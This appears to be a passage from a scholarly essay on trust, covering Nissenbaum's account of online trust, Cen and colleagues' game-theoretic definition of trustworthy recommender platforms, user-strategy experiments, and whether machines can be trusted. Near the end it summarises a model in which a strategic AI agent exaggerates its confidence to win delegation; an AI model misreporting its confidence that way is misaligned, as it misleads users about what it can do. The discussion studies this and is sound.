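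People use a shared history when they have one. In John Brehm and Scott Gates's survey of social workers and their supervisors, published in the 2004 *Trust and distrust in organizations*, trust depended heavily on whether supervisors had opportunities to spend time with their subordinates and train them. In interviews and focus groups for another chapter, patients said they trusted doctors who kept eye contact, listened and let them take part in decisions, all of which a patient can notice in a single appointment. But managed care, in which insurers control much of what doctors may offer, had left patients seeing a succession of doctors, which also affected their trust.

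### What helps trust online, and what gets in its way

Nissenbaum confines her essay to trustees to whom people are willing to attribute intentions, motivations, interests or reasons, including organisations. She sets technical systems aside for pragmatic reasons, although she thinks trust online begins, but doesn't end, with confidence in them. Her conclusions therefore apply directly to the company that runs a website, but she leaves open whether they apply to the software that ranks its pages.

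Nissenbaum and Kramer both include history, group likeness and roles among the things that foster trust. Nissenbaum says more about the trustee's personal qualities. Drawing on Pettit, she lists virtue, loyalty, prudence and the desire to be well thought of as qualities that make people more likely to trust someone. She also says a relationship can foster trust when people share a goal, as passengers and pilots do, or when they take turns being in each other's power. For example, a professor who chairs her department this year has a reason to treat a colleague fairly if he will be chair next year.

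Nissenbaum's most distinctive condition for trust is the setting. People trust more easily where betrayals become public, good conduct is rewarded and bad conduct is punished. It also matters whether a community's stories mock people who are cheated or condemn those who cheat them. Lastly, a society can provide what she calls trust insurance, a safety net for people whose trust is misplaced. Her example is the limit on what cardholders must pay for fraudulent charges.

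In 2001 the Internet hid many of these things. Nissenbaum groups the obstacles under three headings.

**Missing identities.** Nissenbaum compares a person's identity to a thread on which others string their dealings with that person. If a seller can use a new name each week, buyers can't learn from how he treated them last month or find out how he treated others. They can't have a reciprocal relationship with him either, and they may suspect that someone who hides his name doesn't expect to answer for his conduct.

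**Missing personal characteristics.** People online could not see each other's age, clothes or expression, which they would normally use to guess at a stranger's values. In 1999 a thirteen-year-old boy in Haddonfield, New Jersey, made bids totalling $3.2 million on eBay for items that included a van Gogh sketch and a 1971 Corvette. An auctioneer in a saleroom would presumably have noticed his age. His parents managed to get out of paying.

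**Inscrutable contexts.** An online shopkeeper looked much like any other shopkeeper, but customers could not assume that the usual protections were in place. The duties of newer roles, such as bulletin board moderator, were unclear. People also didn't know which norms applied, so caution may have been the most rational attitude for many of them. Nissenbaum called this third obstacle "missing role definition" in *Can Trust be Secured Online*, an earlier version of the essay. The later name, "inscrutable contexts", also covers norms and safety nets.

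She did not think the answer was simply to import offline norms. Many people liked the Internet because it was unfamiliar and its roles were not yet fixed.

The first two obstacles concern strangers who meet through the Internet more than the companies that run it. Someone who watches videos on YouTube knows which company provides them, can read about its past conduct and will find it under the same name tomorrow. But the viewer may not know what duties the company has towards them, or what it is trying to achieve by showing one video rather than another. This uncertainty is closer to Nissenbaum's third obstacle.

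### Accepted vulnerability

Nissenbaum found that every account of trust she studied linked trusting people to being vulnerable to them. Baier defined trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to their lack of good will. The ill will must be possible, because otherwise there would be nothing to trust the other person about. The truster must not expect it, because someone who does, such as a hostage, is vulnerable without trusting. She must also accept the vulnerability, which distinguishes her from someone who is in another's power and either hasn't noticed or can't do anything about it.

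Researchers on organisations use much the same idea. In *Not So Different After All*, Rousseau, Sitkin and colleagues (1998) compared how several disciplines write about trust and defined it as an intention to accept vulnerability based on positive expectations of someone else. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) argued that trust matters in practice because it has to replace supervision in teams that direct themselves.

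Nissenbaum argues that trust involves vulnerability partly by definition. A person facing a violent psychopath in shackles may feel safe, but she does not trust him. The link is also partly empirical, because trust grows only when people have chances to betray each other. Here she draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that the truster must take a real risk and the trustee must be able to abuse that trust. In a case like Hardin's, a supplier can protect her stock by demanding cash on delivery from a new shopkeeper, but after a year she still won't know whether he would have paid her at the end of the month. Nissenbaum gives the example of a busy café where a small sign asks customers to be considerate of people waiting for tables. The café cannot make customers leave promptly, so those who do show something about themselves.

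Nissenbaum's argument is compatible with her approval of trust insurance, which makes trusters less vulnerable without restricting the people they trust. If an insurer covered £60 of the £80 the supplier could lose, she would have no more to lose than to gain, and by Coleman's rule she would need a chance of payment of only 0.5 instead of 0.8. She would take on more new customers and find out which of them pay. The shopkeeper would be as free to cheat as before, whereas cash on delivery takes away his choice. Nissenbaum's argument is strongest against measures like cash on delivery. It doesn't apply to hedges like the producer's second phone number, because they, like insurance, leave the other person free to choose.

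### How security overshoots trust

When Nissenbaum wrote, security experts and promoters of online commerce thought that people would trust if they felt safe. She sorts their methods into three groups. Access control, such as passwords and firewalls, keeps out unwanted people and programs. Identification methods, such as digital signatures and fingerprints, reveal who someone is. Surveillance catches wrongdoers. For example, logs of network activity helped the authorities find David Smith, who had created the Melissa virus.

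Nissenbaum supposes that this programme works perfectly. It would then restore some of the clues that the Internet hides, because people would know who they were dealing with and could look up how they had behaved. She argues that it would still fail to produce trust, because it would do too much in one respect and too little in another.

Security does too much because it replaces trust with certainty. If someone cannot do harm, others don't have to trust them and never learn whether they deserve it. Nissenbaum also quotes Kramer's review of studies in which monitoring undermined trust within organisations and sometimes encouraged the conduct it was supposed to stop. One reason, which Kramer takes from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, is that people who think outside pressures control their behaviour may lose their own motivation to behave well. Pettit similarly warns that heavy regulation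 can drive out opportunities for trust.

Gary Miller, who described the open stores at Hewlett-Packard, shows that self-interest can explain much of this, although it seems to favour the view of trust as an orientation towards people. In his chapter of the 2004 *Trust and distrust in organizations*, a supervisor and a worker make an unspoken exchange. The supervisor watches less closely, which saves him trouble, and the worker puts in more effort than her contract requires. If she slacks, he can start watching her again, and if he watches her, she can "work to rule", doing the bare minimum. The arrangement can last without either liking the other, provided they expect to go on working together. If the supervisor installs a camera, he breaks the bargain and the worker's effort falls.

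Miller's explanation depends on the future, so it would not cover a temporary worker on her last afternoon. If a camera made her work less hard too, that would better support Cialdini's explanation. Some monitoring can support trust among colleagues, even if it does nothing for their trust in the boss, because people contribute more willingly to a shared effort when they believe that anyone who shirks will be penalized fairly.

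In *Can Blockchain Manage Trust in Organizations*, De Cremer and Pang (2022) reach a conclusion about blockchain close to the one Nissenbaum reached about earlier technology. A blockchain is a shared record that no single participant can alter without the others noticing. They think it is unsuitable for building trust inside an organisation, where trust needs room for vulnerability. They find it more promising between organisations, because it can act as an intermediary that enforces the rules.

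### Posner's objection

The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner wrote in 1978 that trust is merely "an imperfect substitute for information". He thought people do not value trust for itself, so they lose nothing when full information makes it unnecessary. A supplier who could see the future would deliver only to customers who were going to pay, and it would be strange for her to wish she were still guessing.

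Nissenbaum answers that people can be certain of their safety online only if somebody restricts what they can do there, decides in advance whom they may deal with, and watches them. She accepts such controls for flights, banks, prisons and nuclear power plants, but not for the rest of life online, where she expects that creative, political and unconventional activity would suffer most under constant scrutiny. Following Luhmann, she says that trust and security both help people cope with a complicated world. Trust lets them act in it as it is, while security makes it simpler. She compares the alternatives to a virtual New York and a virtual Singapore.

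Posner could accept most of this. He claimed that certainty is better than trust, and Nissenbaum replies mainly that certainty is hard to obtain. If it became easy to obtain, she would need to show that trust has value of its own. She begins to do this when she writes that to trust people is to acknowledge them as free agents, which is part of what makes trusting and being trusted exhilarating. Simpson's point about friendship would strengthen her case, since friends who trusted each other only because they lacked information would be missing something that matters in a friendship.

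Nissenbaum also treats knowing what people will do as the same as preventing them from doing anything else. A woman who is certain, after thirty years, that her husband will keep a secret has not restricted him at all, and many people would call this the best kind of trust. Nissenbaum's argument about freedom does not apply to that kind of certainty, but it does apply to most of the certainty available online, because companies and governments get their information by watching people, and people behave differently when they know they are being watched.

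### How security undershoots trust

Nissenbaum also argues that even perfect security would protect people from the wrong threats. Security experts worry about outsiders, such as hackers and thieves. They pay much less attention to insiders, by which she means people and organisations with accepted access to others' lives online. Respectable companies track what people do on the Web, collect personal information without permission, leave cookies on their computers to recognise them later, and fill their mailboxes with advertising. A firewall doesn't stop any of this, because these companies already have access.

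Nissenbaum compares online security with home security. People fit padlocks and burglar alarms, yet in figures that the US Department of Justice published in 1994, strangers committed only 22% of the murders in which the relationship between killer and victim was known. Acquaintances committed 44% and family members 20%. Locks therefore leave much of the danger in place, but the comparison does not establish that insiders online did more harm than hackers. Nissenbaum believes that outsiders get more attention than the harm they do warrants, but she gives no figures for the harm done by either group.

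Her claim about trust doesn't depend on that comparison. She argues that people's trust responds at least as much to what they think others intend as to what others do. Becker holds that trust can survive a lot of incompetence and even greed so long as people believe the other party means well. The psychologist Tom Tyler found that how positive people felt after dealing with the police and the courts depended more on the motives they attributed to the officials than on whether they had won their case. Slovic, who studies how people perceive risk, traced French acceptance of nuclear power partly to the belief that the state ran the programme more for public service than for profit.

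People cannot see motives directly, so they infer them from interests. A company can therefore lose its users' trust without changing what it does, if they notice that its interests differ from theirs. Nissenbaum thinks this happened with tracking on the Web. Many people were at first willing to see it as harmless or even friendly, but it began to look like a betrayal once they noticed how far the trackers' interests in profit and power differed from their own.

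Nissenbaum wants areas of high security where people need them and a minimum of protection against catastrophe everywhere else. She leaves the rest to education, shared norms and "comfort for the hurt". But she insists that none of this will be enough unless someone also deals with the imbalance of power between individuals and the organisations that build the online world.

She disagrees with Hardin about motives, although Cen and colleagues draw on both. She imagines a politician who expresses concern about a problem because he wants to win an election. Voters may be glad of his concern, she says, but if they think he only wants votes, they have no grounds for trusting him. For Hardin, the politician's ambition would make him trustworthy to voters if he wants to keep their support after the election and sees that he must look after their interests to do so. The two would therefore disagree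 about a company that treats its users well solely to keep them, though they would agree about one that profits by exploiting its users.

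## The case that the five elements carry over to platforms

People who plan their clicks to shape their feeds are doing work that a better platform would do for them. Cen and colleagues base their definition of a trustworthy platform on this idea. They compare two people with the same tastes, one who clicks on whatever appeals at the moment and one who plans each click with the algorithm in mind. The platform is trustworthy for people with those tastes if the first person does well enough and the planner does no better. This definition doesn't depend on the company's motives, so it avoids the disagreement between Hardin and Nissenbaum.

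### The game

The definition rests on a game between one platform and one user. The platform first commits to a strategy, which consists of a finite set of user models and an algorithm. Each model is a guess about how the user might respond to recommendations, and the algorithm turns the platform's current belief about the models into new recommendations. The user, who knows this strategy, then chooses a response rule, q, which gives the probability of each possible behaviour, such as clicking or ignoring, for every possible recommendation.

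After that, the same steps repeat without end:

1. The platform makes a recommendation, Z.
2. The user responds with a behaviour, B, according to the rule q.
3. The user collects a payoff U(Z, B) and the platform collects a payoff V(Z, B).
4. The platform updates its belief about the user.

The belief, μ, is a list of probabilities, one for each user model. The platform updates it by Bayes' rule:

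new μ(m) = μ(m) × m(B | Z) / Σₙ μ(n) × n(B | Z)

Here m(B | Z) is the chance of the user's response if model m were correct, and the sum runs over all the models. A model's probability rises when the response was more likely under that model than under the others.

The algorithm may optimize for revenue, users' welfare or anything else, and its recommendations can be rides or job candidates as well as films or posts. Uber proposes a ride, and the driver accepts it, declines it, or accepts and then cancels. A hiring service scores job candidates, and the employer decides whom to interview.

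### Naive and strategic users

A naive user picks the behaviour with the highest immediate payoff, choosing at random among ties. This rule, q_naive, stays the same whatever algorithm the platform uses.

A strategic user works out where the platform's belief will eventually settle under each possible rule and, if it could settle in more than one place, plans for the worst of them. Let W(q) be the user's long-run average payoff per recommendation under rule q in that worst case. The strategic user chooses the rule, q*, that maximises W(q) minus a penalty for the effort of departing from naive behaviour.

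This user has no discount factor, unlike the shopkeeper deciding whether to pay his supplier. Cen and colleagues think people consider how a platform will use their data without giving much thought to when. If users did discount the future, a platform could discourage strategic behaviour by waiting a few months before learning from new clicks. Cen and colleagues doubt that this would work.

A platform is κ-trustworthy for a user if it meets two conditions:

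- **No gain from strategy:** W(q*) ≤ W(q_naive). The user does no better by planning ahead than by doing what is best at the moment.
- **Minimum payoff:** W(q_naive) ≥ κ. A naive user receives a long-run average payoff of at least κ.

Since q* is the best rule available, W(q*) can never be lower than W(q_naive), so a platform meets the no-gain condition only when the two are equal. Cen, Ilyas and Madry described trust by this condition alone in an earlier workshop paper, *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Trust in Recommendation*. They said that users who trust a platform do best in the long run by acting greedily, and so report their preferences truthfully. But a platform that gave every user a payoff of −1 whatever they did would also meet the condition, because nobody could gain by planning. The minimum payoff requirement rules out such a platform for any κ above −1. Cen and colleagues compare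 this requirement to individual rationality, the economic principle that people should be better off taking part than staying away.

### An illustration with twenty films

Cen and colleagues illustrate the game with a recommender that sorts films into horror and comedy. The numbers here are invented to fit their example.

The platform has twenty films in two groups, ten horror films and ten comedies. The user likes eight of the horror films and two of the comedies. The user gets 1 for clicking on a film they like, −1 for clicking on one they dislike, and 0 for ignoring a film. The platform gets 1 for any click. It has three user models: people who click only on horror, people who click only on comedy, and people who click on both. In each model, people click on 80% of the films in the groups they watch. The platform recommends each film in proportion to the chance that the user will click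 on it.

If the three models start out equally likely, the user's first click on a horror film rules out "only comedy" and leaves the other two at 1/2 each. If the user then ignores a comedy, the probability of "only horror" rises to 5/6, because someone who watches only horror always ignores comedies, while someone who watches both ignores a fifth of them. But once the user clicks on one of the two comedies they like, the probability of "only horror" falls to zero and stays there.

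A naive user will eventually click on one of those comedies. The platform then settles on "both" and recommends all twenty films equally often. The user likes ten of them, so the average payoff is 0.5 per recommendation. A strategic user never clicks on a comedy, so the platform settles on "only horror". The user likes eight of the ten films it then recommends, so the average payoff is 0.8. The platform therefore fails the no-gain condition and is not κ-trustworthy for this user at any κ.

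These figures leave out effort and the random recommendations the platform makes to learn the user's tastes, but neither makes much difference. If a tenth of the recommendations were random, the strategic user would still get 0.76 before effort, and only about one recommendation in a hundred would be a comedy they liked but had to pass up.

The strategic user isn't cheating the platform, which now gets clicks on 80% of its recommendations instead of 50%. But the platform's data wrongly indicate that the user has no interest in comedy.

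Now suppose the platform adds a user model in which people click on exactly these ten films. A naive user's clicks will lead to that model being selected by the platform, which then recommends only films the user likes. The payoff rises to 1, which no strategy can beat, so the platform is 1-trustworthy for this user.

The toy platform is unusual because its models give some clicks a probability of exactly zero, so a single click can permanently rule out a model. If the models gave those clicks a small probability instead, an occasional click on a comedy might make little difference, and the user would not have to be so strict. The general point would still hold, because the user would still gain by clicking on fewer comedies than they liked.

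### When strategic behaviour helps the platform, and when it harms it

As long as the platform keeps the same strategy, users who plan ahead often benefit it. Cen and colleagues prove that a platform never does worse with a strategic user than with a naive one when the platform and user have identical payoffs, or in cases like the film example, where the platform benefits from every click and the user from only some. They describe this as coordination, in which the user steers the platform towards recommendations that suit both.

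The platform's data can mislead it when it wants to change what it recommends. Suppose it decides to show violent films only a twentieth as often as before, and the violent films are the eight horror films the user likes and the eight comedies the user dislikes. If the user goes on clicking only on horror, 17% of the recommendations will be films they like. If they switch to clicking only on comedy, 83% will be. From its data, the platform would expect the user to click only on horror, but the user would click only on comedy. Cen and colleagues prove that, in some cases like this, a platform will expect a change to reduce clicks when it would increase them.

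More detailed user models do not solve the problem. Even if the platform can represent almost any pattern of behaviour, a tiny change to the algorithm can make its prediction almost as wrong as possible. If users are naive, however, the platform can reach any level of accuracy by making its models detailed enough.

Adding a user model can even leave the platform worse off. The strategic user in the film example wants the platform to mistake them for a pure horror fan. If the platform's engineers add a model that matches those misleading clicks more closely but leads to a worse feed, the pretence stops working. The user then has to pretend harder or give up, and either may reduce clicks.

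These proofs show that at least one combination of tastes and algorithms produces such failures, but not how often real platforms run into one. At least one platform seems to have misinterpreted its users' behaviour in a related way. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment on a short-video platform, where a temporary campaign meant to do social good changed what people watched. The recommender learned from that behaviour, and the platform became more engaging even after the campaign ended. The users weren't trying to steer the recommender, but it had treated their response to special circumstances as a guide to their lasting tastes.

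Users can also steer a platform together. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) studies campaigns in which people deliberately engage with content they think an algorithm suppresses. In the paper's model, the recommender keeps only the strongest patterns in its users' ratings, so it can drop a small group's tastes entirely. If enough mainstream users overrate something the small group likes, that group's pattern becomes strong enough for the recommender to keep. If they overrate it too much, the recommender misclassifies them as members of the group. Within those limits, some people get better recommendations and nobody gets worse ones. A platform that profits from engagement also gains, even though the campaigners meant to protest against it.

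Fedorova and colleagues then used data from the book site Goodreads to simulate a campaign in which 80% of the people who mainly read the most popular books added books by neglected authors to their shelves. Recommendations improved considerably for the readers the campaign was meant to help, with very little loss of accuracy overall. This extends the finding that strategic behaviour can help a platform. It also shows a limit of the no-gain condition, which is based only on a user's personal gain and so doesn't cover people who plan their clicks for somebody else's benefit.

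### Evidence that people behave this way

Surveys suggest that some users do act strategically, which gives platforms a reason to worry about this. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) found in a large online survey that people choose content to influence later recommendations. In the survey by Fedorova and colleagues, 32 out of 100 people said they had tried to influence what *other* users saw. *Recommender Ecosystems*, a later review of open problems by Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz, nevertheless remarks in passing that strategic reporting by users "may be rare".

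People may not describe their own habits accurately, though, so Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested how people behave in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. They recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or produced extreme results. Each participant used a specially built music player for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or replay songs. The player chose songs at random, regardless of what participants did. The groups of participants differed only in what they read about the player.

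Half the participants read that the study would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. The other half read that it would learn what people in general like. Before the second session, some participants also read that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more weight to how long they listened. The rest got no information about how the algorithm learned.

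| What participants read | Average effect |
|---|---|
| The algorithm pays more attention to likes and dislikes | 2.9 more likes and dislikes than with no information |
| The algorithm pays more attention to listening time | 3.0 fewer likes and dislikes than with no information |
| Personal recommendations will follow | 3.6 more likes and dislikes, 3.0 more skips within five seconds and 6.9 more clicks on other controls than without this prospect |

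Participants who read about likes rated 11.7 songs on average, about 80% more than the 6.4 rated by those who read about listening time. The first group may have pressed the buttons more because they thought the researchers wanted them to. But that doesn't easily explain why the second group pressed them less, since their instructions never mentioned the buttons. They seem to have concluded that likes no longer mattered much.

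Other results fit the theory less well. It predicts that participants who read about listening time would linger on songs they liked and hurry past the rest. Their listening times varied more, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The theory also predicts that information about the algorithm would matter more to participants who expected recommendations from it, but the researchers found no strong sign that it did. Cen and colleagues suggest that people brought assumptions from services like Spotify. That is plausible, but it would mean that some of the behaviour was habit rather than the careful planning in the model.

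Afterwards the researchers asked participants whether they ever "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. About 47% described clearly strategic behaviour, 28% did not, and the remaining answers were unclear. These figures are rough, because ChatGPT sorted the answers in ten sessions and the results varied a lot between them. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated because they wanted to hear more punk. Another leaves the room while videos they dislike are playing, so that YouTube can't infer their preferences.

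The experiment did not test whether any of this gets people better recommendations, and it does not show that they distrust the algorithm. A listener who presses "like" more often because the player takes likes into account is being helpful, which raises a problem for the definition. In the model, pressing "like" does not make a song more enjoyable, and naive users choose at random between equally enjoyable behaviours. Even an honest thumbs-up therefore counts as strategic if the user gives it to inform the platform. A platform that made excellent use of honest ratings would fail the no-gain condition, because its users would do better by rating honestly than at random.

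This can't be what Cen and colleagues intended. Parents who tell a sitter that their child is allergic to nuts are thinking ahead, but nobody would say that they distrust her. The definition works for the twenty films because clicking on a film is both how users enjoy it and the only signal the platform receives, so acting greedily and reporting truthfully are the same. When they differ, it would be better to ask whether users gain by *misleading* the platform. Under that test, the thumbs-up for Blink-182 would still count against a music service, but an honest thumbs-up would not.

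### Two remedies

Cen and colleagues give three reasons why people act strategically on platforms. The platform's models may not fit them. They may have moods or needs that the platform cannot detect, like a shopper who usually wants everyday clothes but this week needs something for a wedding. Or the platform may model them accurately and still respond badly, for instance by following one click on a cat video with fifty more.

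Making strategic behaviour harder on a platform may not, by itself, help anyone. If YouTube recommended only videos that everybody hates, nobody could gain by behaving strategically. Cen and colleagues prefer to make strategic behaviour less worthwhile, and they suggest two ways to do this.

One is to offer several algorithms and let users choose, as Twitter did with its personalised, chronological and trending feeds. In the film example, a user who could select a horror feed would get 0.8 without pretending to dislike comedy. Cen and colleagues argue that a choice of algorithms guarantees users at least as high a long-run payoff as a single algorithm, since they can ignore the ones that don't suit them.

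This assumes that an algorithm people have stopped using no longer affects them. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one used the platform more, and their political opinions became more conservative. According to Digital Content Next's *Algorithms alter political information flow on X feeds* (2026), turning the algorithm off does not necessarily reverse such effects, because it has already changed whose posts appear in a user's feed. Someone who tries the personalised feed for a month and goes back may therefore find that their chronological feed has changed.

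The other remedy is to let users say what they want. They can use feedback to tell the platform that its models don't fit them. If giving feedback takes little effort and the platform uses it well, people have less reason to signal their preferences through clicks. Strictly, giving feedback also fits the definition of strategic behavior, which is another reason to count only misleading signals as strategic.

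Feedback buttons can fall short, as TikTok's does. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't for You*, used accounts they controlled to send TikTok explicit signals and implicit ones, such as how long an account watched a video. Marking a video "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit way to remove unwanted content, but the option is hard to find in the interface. Once the accounts stopped sending negative signals about a topic, it filled many of their feeds again. Users of such a platform have to keep giving the same feedback, which takes more effort than Cen and colleagues had in mind.

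*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) helps explain why even a small button can matter. It reverses the order of moves, so that users first commit to a way of behaving and the algorithm then responds as best it can. Each user has a deliberate side, which decides whether to start watching, and an impulsive side, which decides when to stop. Suppose a tempting video holds someone for thirty minutes on average and a worthwhile one for ten. An algorithm designed to maximize viewing time will do better with the tempting kind unless the person refuses it more than two-thirds of the time, because watching it a third of the time still averages ten minutes.

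Each time users refuse a recommendation, they give up a little pleasure now for better recommendations later, so refusing benefits only those who look far enough ahead. Shirali proves that those who don't will end up serving the algorithm's goal instead of their own. Users need much less foresight if they can make an extra click whose only purpose is to show that they don't want something.

This is awkward for Cen and colleagues in two ways. First, their strategic user has unlimited foresight, so a platform can fail the no-gain condition because of an advantage that hardly any real person would gain. Second, their naive user always does what is best at the moment. Someone who keeps watching videos they get little from is neither naive nor strategic by these definitions, so a platform could meet both conditions while serving that person badly.

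### How well the definition fits the five elements

Cen and colleagues argue that their definition reflects all five elements of trust between people. It most closely matches the element that trust depends on the parties, because payoffs and best responses differ from user to user. Someone who likes all ten horror films and no comedies gets a payoff of 1 from the original film platform just by clicking naively. The platform is therefore 1-trustworthy for that person, but not trustworthy at all for the user who also likes two comedies.

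The game captures overlapping interests better than the definition of κ-trustworthiness does. In the game, the user and the platform have separate payoffs, U and V, which can overlap without being identical. But neither condition for κ-trustworthiness mentions V. A television channel that showed everyone the same ten films would be 1-trustworthy for a viewer who happened to like them all, even though it took no account of that viewer, just as Kant took no account of his neighbours when he set out on his walk. The definition requires only that the outcome serve the user's interests, while Hardin also requires that the trustee had those interests in view.

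The minimum payoff corresponds to expected gain, but the two conditions together can give odd rankings. A platform that gives users a payoff of 0.1 whatever they do is 0.1-trustworthy, while the original film platform is not trustworthy at any level, although it gives a naive user 0.5. Cen and colleagues could reply that κ should reflect what a user needs to stay. If a rival platform offers 0.4, a payoff of 0.1 is too low, and neither platform counts as trustworthy. They could add that being useful is different from being trustworthy. For example, a brilliant sitter whom the parents must phone every half hour may be better for the child than a dull one they can leave alone.

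The user is vulnerable in the game because the platform's choices affect what they receive. An Uber driver who is offered only badly paid rides will do badly under any strategy. The user in the film example is much less exposed, since they can ignore every recommendation and lose only the chance of a good film. Both conditions also concern averages, which can hide rare but very large losses.

Cen and colleagues accept that perception significantly affects trust, but say that leaving it aside brings them closer to Hardin. They are right that he grounds trustworthiness in the parties' interests, but he treats trust as a belief about those interests, and that belief can be wrong.

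The music experiment makes perception harder to leave aside, because the researchers changed only what participants believed and their behaviour still changed. A platform could meet both conditions and still collect misleading data if its users had not noticed. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes how people use "folk theories" of how algorithms work to steer their feeds, and argues that designers of feedback tools need to know where those theories are wrong. Cen and colleagues expect that imperfect knowledge would only worsen the problems they describe. A simple way to add perception to their account is to say that a user trusts a platform when they believe it is κ-trustworthy for them.

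The assumption of perfect knowledge causes more difficulty for repeated dealings. Cen and colleagues say that a continuing relationship matters to their account in two ways: people act strategically only because they expect to be back, and most platforms need their users to return. The first is built into the game. Many companies do need returning users, but the definition of κ-trustworthiness doesn't require this, so a platform that didn't care about keeping its users would still meet it if it had committed to the right algorithm.

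Once the platform has committed to a strategy, it also has very little left to decide. The supplier had to wonder each month whether the shopkeeper would pay, because the shopkeeper could always keep the money. The user in this game knows the platform's whole strategy in advance, and the platform can't depart from it. The user is therefore dealing with a technical system of the kind Nissenbaum excluded from her account. Cen and colleagues consider what happens when a company changes its algorithm, but their users adjust to the new one without ever worrying beforehand that it might be worse.

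Other models let the trustee choose how to behave. *Trust or Check?* (2026) describes a repeated game in which AI developers decide whether to behave safely while users adjust how much they trust the developers. In this game, strong penalties make safe conduct more attractive in the long run, while weak ones let unsafe developers persist or take over. Hardin would say that users who count on those penalties are relying on the regulator rather than trusting the developers.

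*The Confidence Game* (2026) comes closer to the relationship Hardin describes. An AI agent reports high or low confidence about a task, and the user decides whether to delegate it. An honest agent reports truthfully, while a strategic one may exaggerate because it earns something whenever the user delegates. The user doesn't know which kind of agent it is and has to judge from its record. The agent's future earnings depend on what the user comes to believe, so it has something to lose by exaggerating today, which puts the user in much the same position as the supplier.

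## The case that machines can be relied on but not trusted

The AI agent in *The Confidence Game* has something to lose because the paper's model gives it earnings of its own. Many philosophers think real machines have no stake in how things turn out, and that people can therefore rely on them but cannot trust them.

Suppose the parents go to dinner next door. Instead of hiring a sitter, they leave an AI monitor by the cot, which will phone them if the child cries. The argument that they rely on the monitor without trusting it has three steps:

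1. To trust someone is to rely on them because of something about them as an agent, such as their goodwill, a commitment they have, or the fact that they answer for what they do.
2. The monitor has no goodwill and no commitments, and it doesn't answer for anything.
3. So the parents can only rely on it. If they think they trust it, they are mistaken about what it is.

People who disagree about what trust is can still accept this argument, because the monitor seems not to qualify for trust under any account in the first step. Some go further and say that talk of trusting artefacts is a category mistake. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) attributes this view to Freiman, for whom relying on a technology is only acting on the probability that it will work.

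The philosopher Mark Ryan applies the argument to AI at length in *In AI We Trust* (2020), a response to an expert group set up by the European Commission. The group wanted people to be able to trust AI technology itself as well as the organisations behind it. Ryan lists five components of trust: the truster is confident in the trustee, believes the trustee is competent, is vulnerable to what the trustee does, may feel betrayed if let down, and expects the trustee to act from goodwill or from a commitment to their relationship. He thinks AI can meet the first three conditions but fails the last two. Passengers can be confident in a self-driving car, for example, and the car can be competent and can hurt them.

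Ryan accepts that AI can be trusted on what he calls the rational account, which treats trust as a prediction about what the trustee will do. But he denies that a prediction is enough for trust. In an example he takes from Nancy Potter, a sexist employer treats the women on his staff properly because he fears legal sanctions. The women can rely on him as long as he stays afraid, but Ryan thinks it would be wrong to say they trust him. People can also trust someone more than that person's record supports, as when they make a peace treaty with someone who broke the last one.

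Hardin's theory also requires more than a prediction. *Limits of trust in medical AI* points out that, on this theory, the truster must believe the trustee has the right motivation. The frightened employer lacks that motivation, and so does the monitor, which does not want the parents to use it again next Friday. The argument therefore works even on a theory that doesn't require goodwill.

### Goodwill, commitment and responsibility

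The most familiar version of the argument is based on goodwill. *Limits of trust in medical AI* uses Baier's and Jones's accounts to argue that patients cannot trust an AI system as they trust a doctor, because the system has no goodwill towards them and no motivation to act in their interests. Ryan adds a reason from Jones's early account, which requires the trustee to be moved by the thought that someone is counting on her. He says that engineers may program something like motives into a machine, but that a machine that feels nothing cannot be moved, and nothing that happens matters to it.

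This version depends on what "goodwill" means. If it means a friendly feeling, the account excludes much of the trust between people. The philosopher Onora O'Neill observes that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting any goodwill. If goodwill also covers conscientiousness, the account includes the doctor, but it might also include a machine that reliably puts patients first. Jones later gave up the account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she worried that a broad definition would turn goodwill into "a meaningless catchall".

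Ryan can still exclude the machine because he requires feeling as well as considerate behaviour, so his conclusion rests on the claim that AI systems are not conscious. That claim is easy to grant for a baby monitor, but for more sophisticated systems it needs an argument about consciousness, which a theory of trust doesn't provide.

Hawley's account avoids this problem because it only requires a trustee to act in accordance with a commitment, whatever the motive. Roles can confer commitments, and the monitor's role is to listen for crying, so someone might say that the monitor has a commitment to listen.

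The critic can reply that a role creates a commitment only for someone who could have turned it down or could ask to be released from it. A sitter can say that she isn't free on Friday, but the monitor has no way to decline. The manufacturer made any promise printed on the box, such as a call within ten seconds. On Hawley's account, the parents can also trust the manufacturer to keep a promise it made to somebody else, such as a safety regulator. In her example, a parent trusts a daughter's friend to bring the daughter home from a party because of the friend's promise to the daughter.

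Holton's account is about the truster, who treats the trustee as a person responsible for their actions. People can take this attitude towards a machine, as they briefly do when they shout at a printer, so anyone who denies that machines can be trusted has to show that the attitude is a mistake. Ryan argues that a trustee must be an appropriate target of blame, and must be able to understand what the truster expects and decide whether to do it. For example, if a man's friend promises to keep his secret, and the secret is that he has a kidnapped politician in his basement, a trustworthy friend can see that the promise should be broken.

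The philosopher Herman Tavani imagines a self-driving car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. When Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, he tells the robot to drive through a red light, and it refuses. Tavani feels let down, but concedes that it would be unfair to accuse Johnny-Bot of betraying him, because its software left it unable to do anything else. That reason is weaker than it looks, because people's choices have causes too, and many philosophers think people can still be responsible for them. Ryan's requirement gives a better reason, since Johnny-Bot applied its rule without being able to judge whether an emergency justified breaking it, though a more capable machine might be able to.

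### Leaving the motive open

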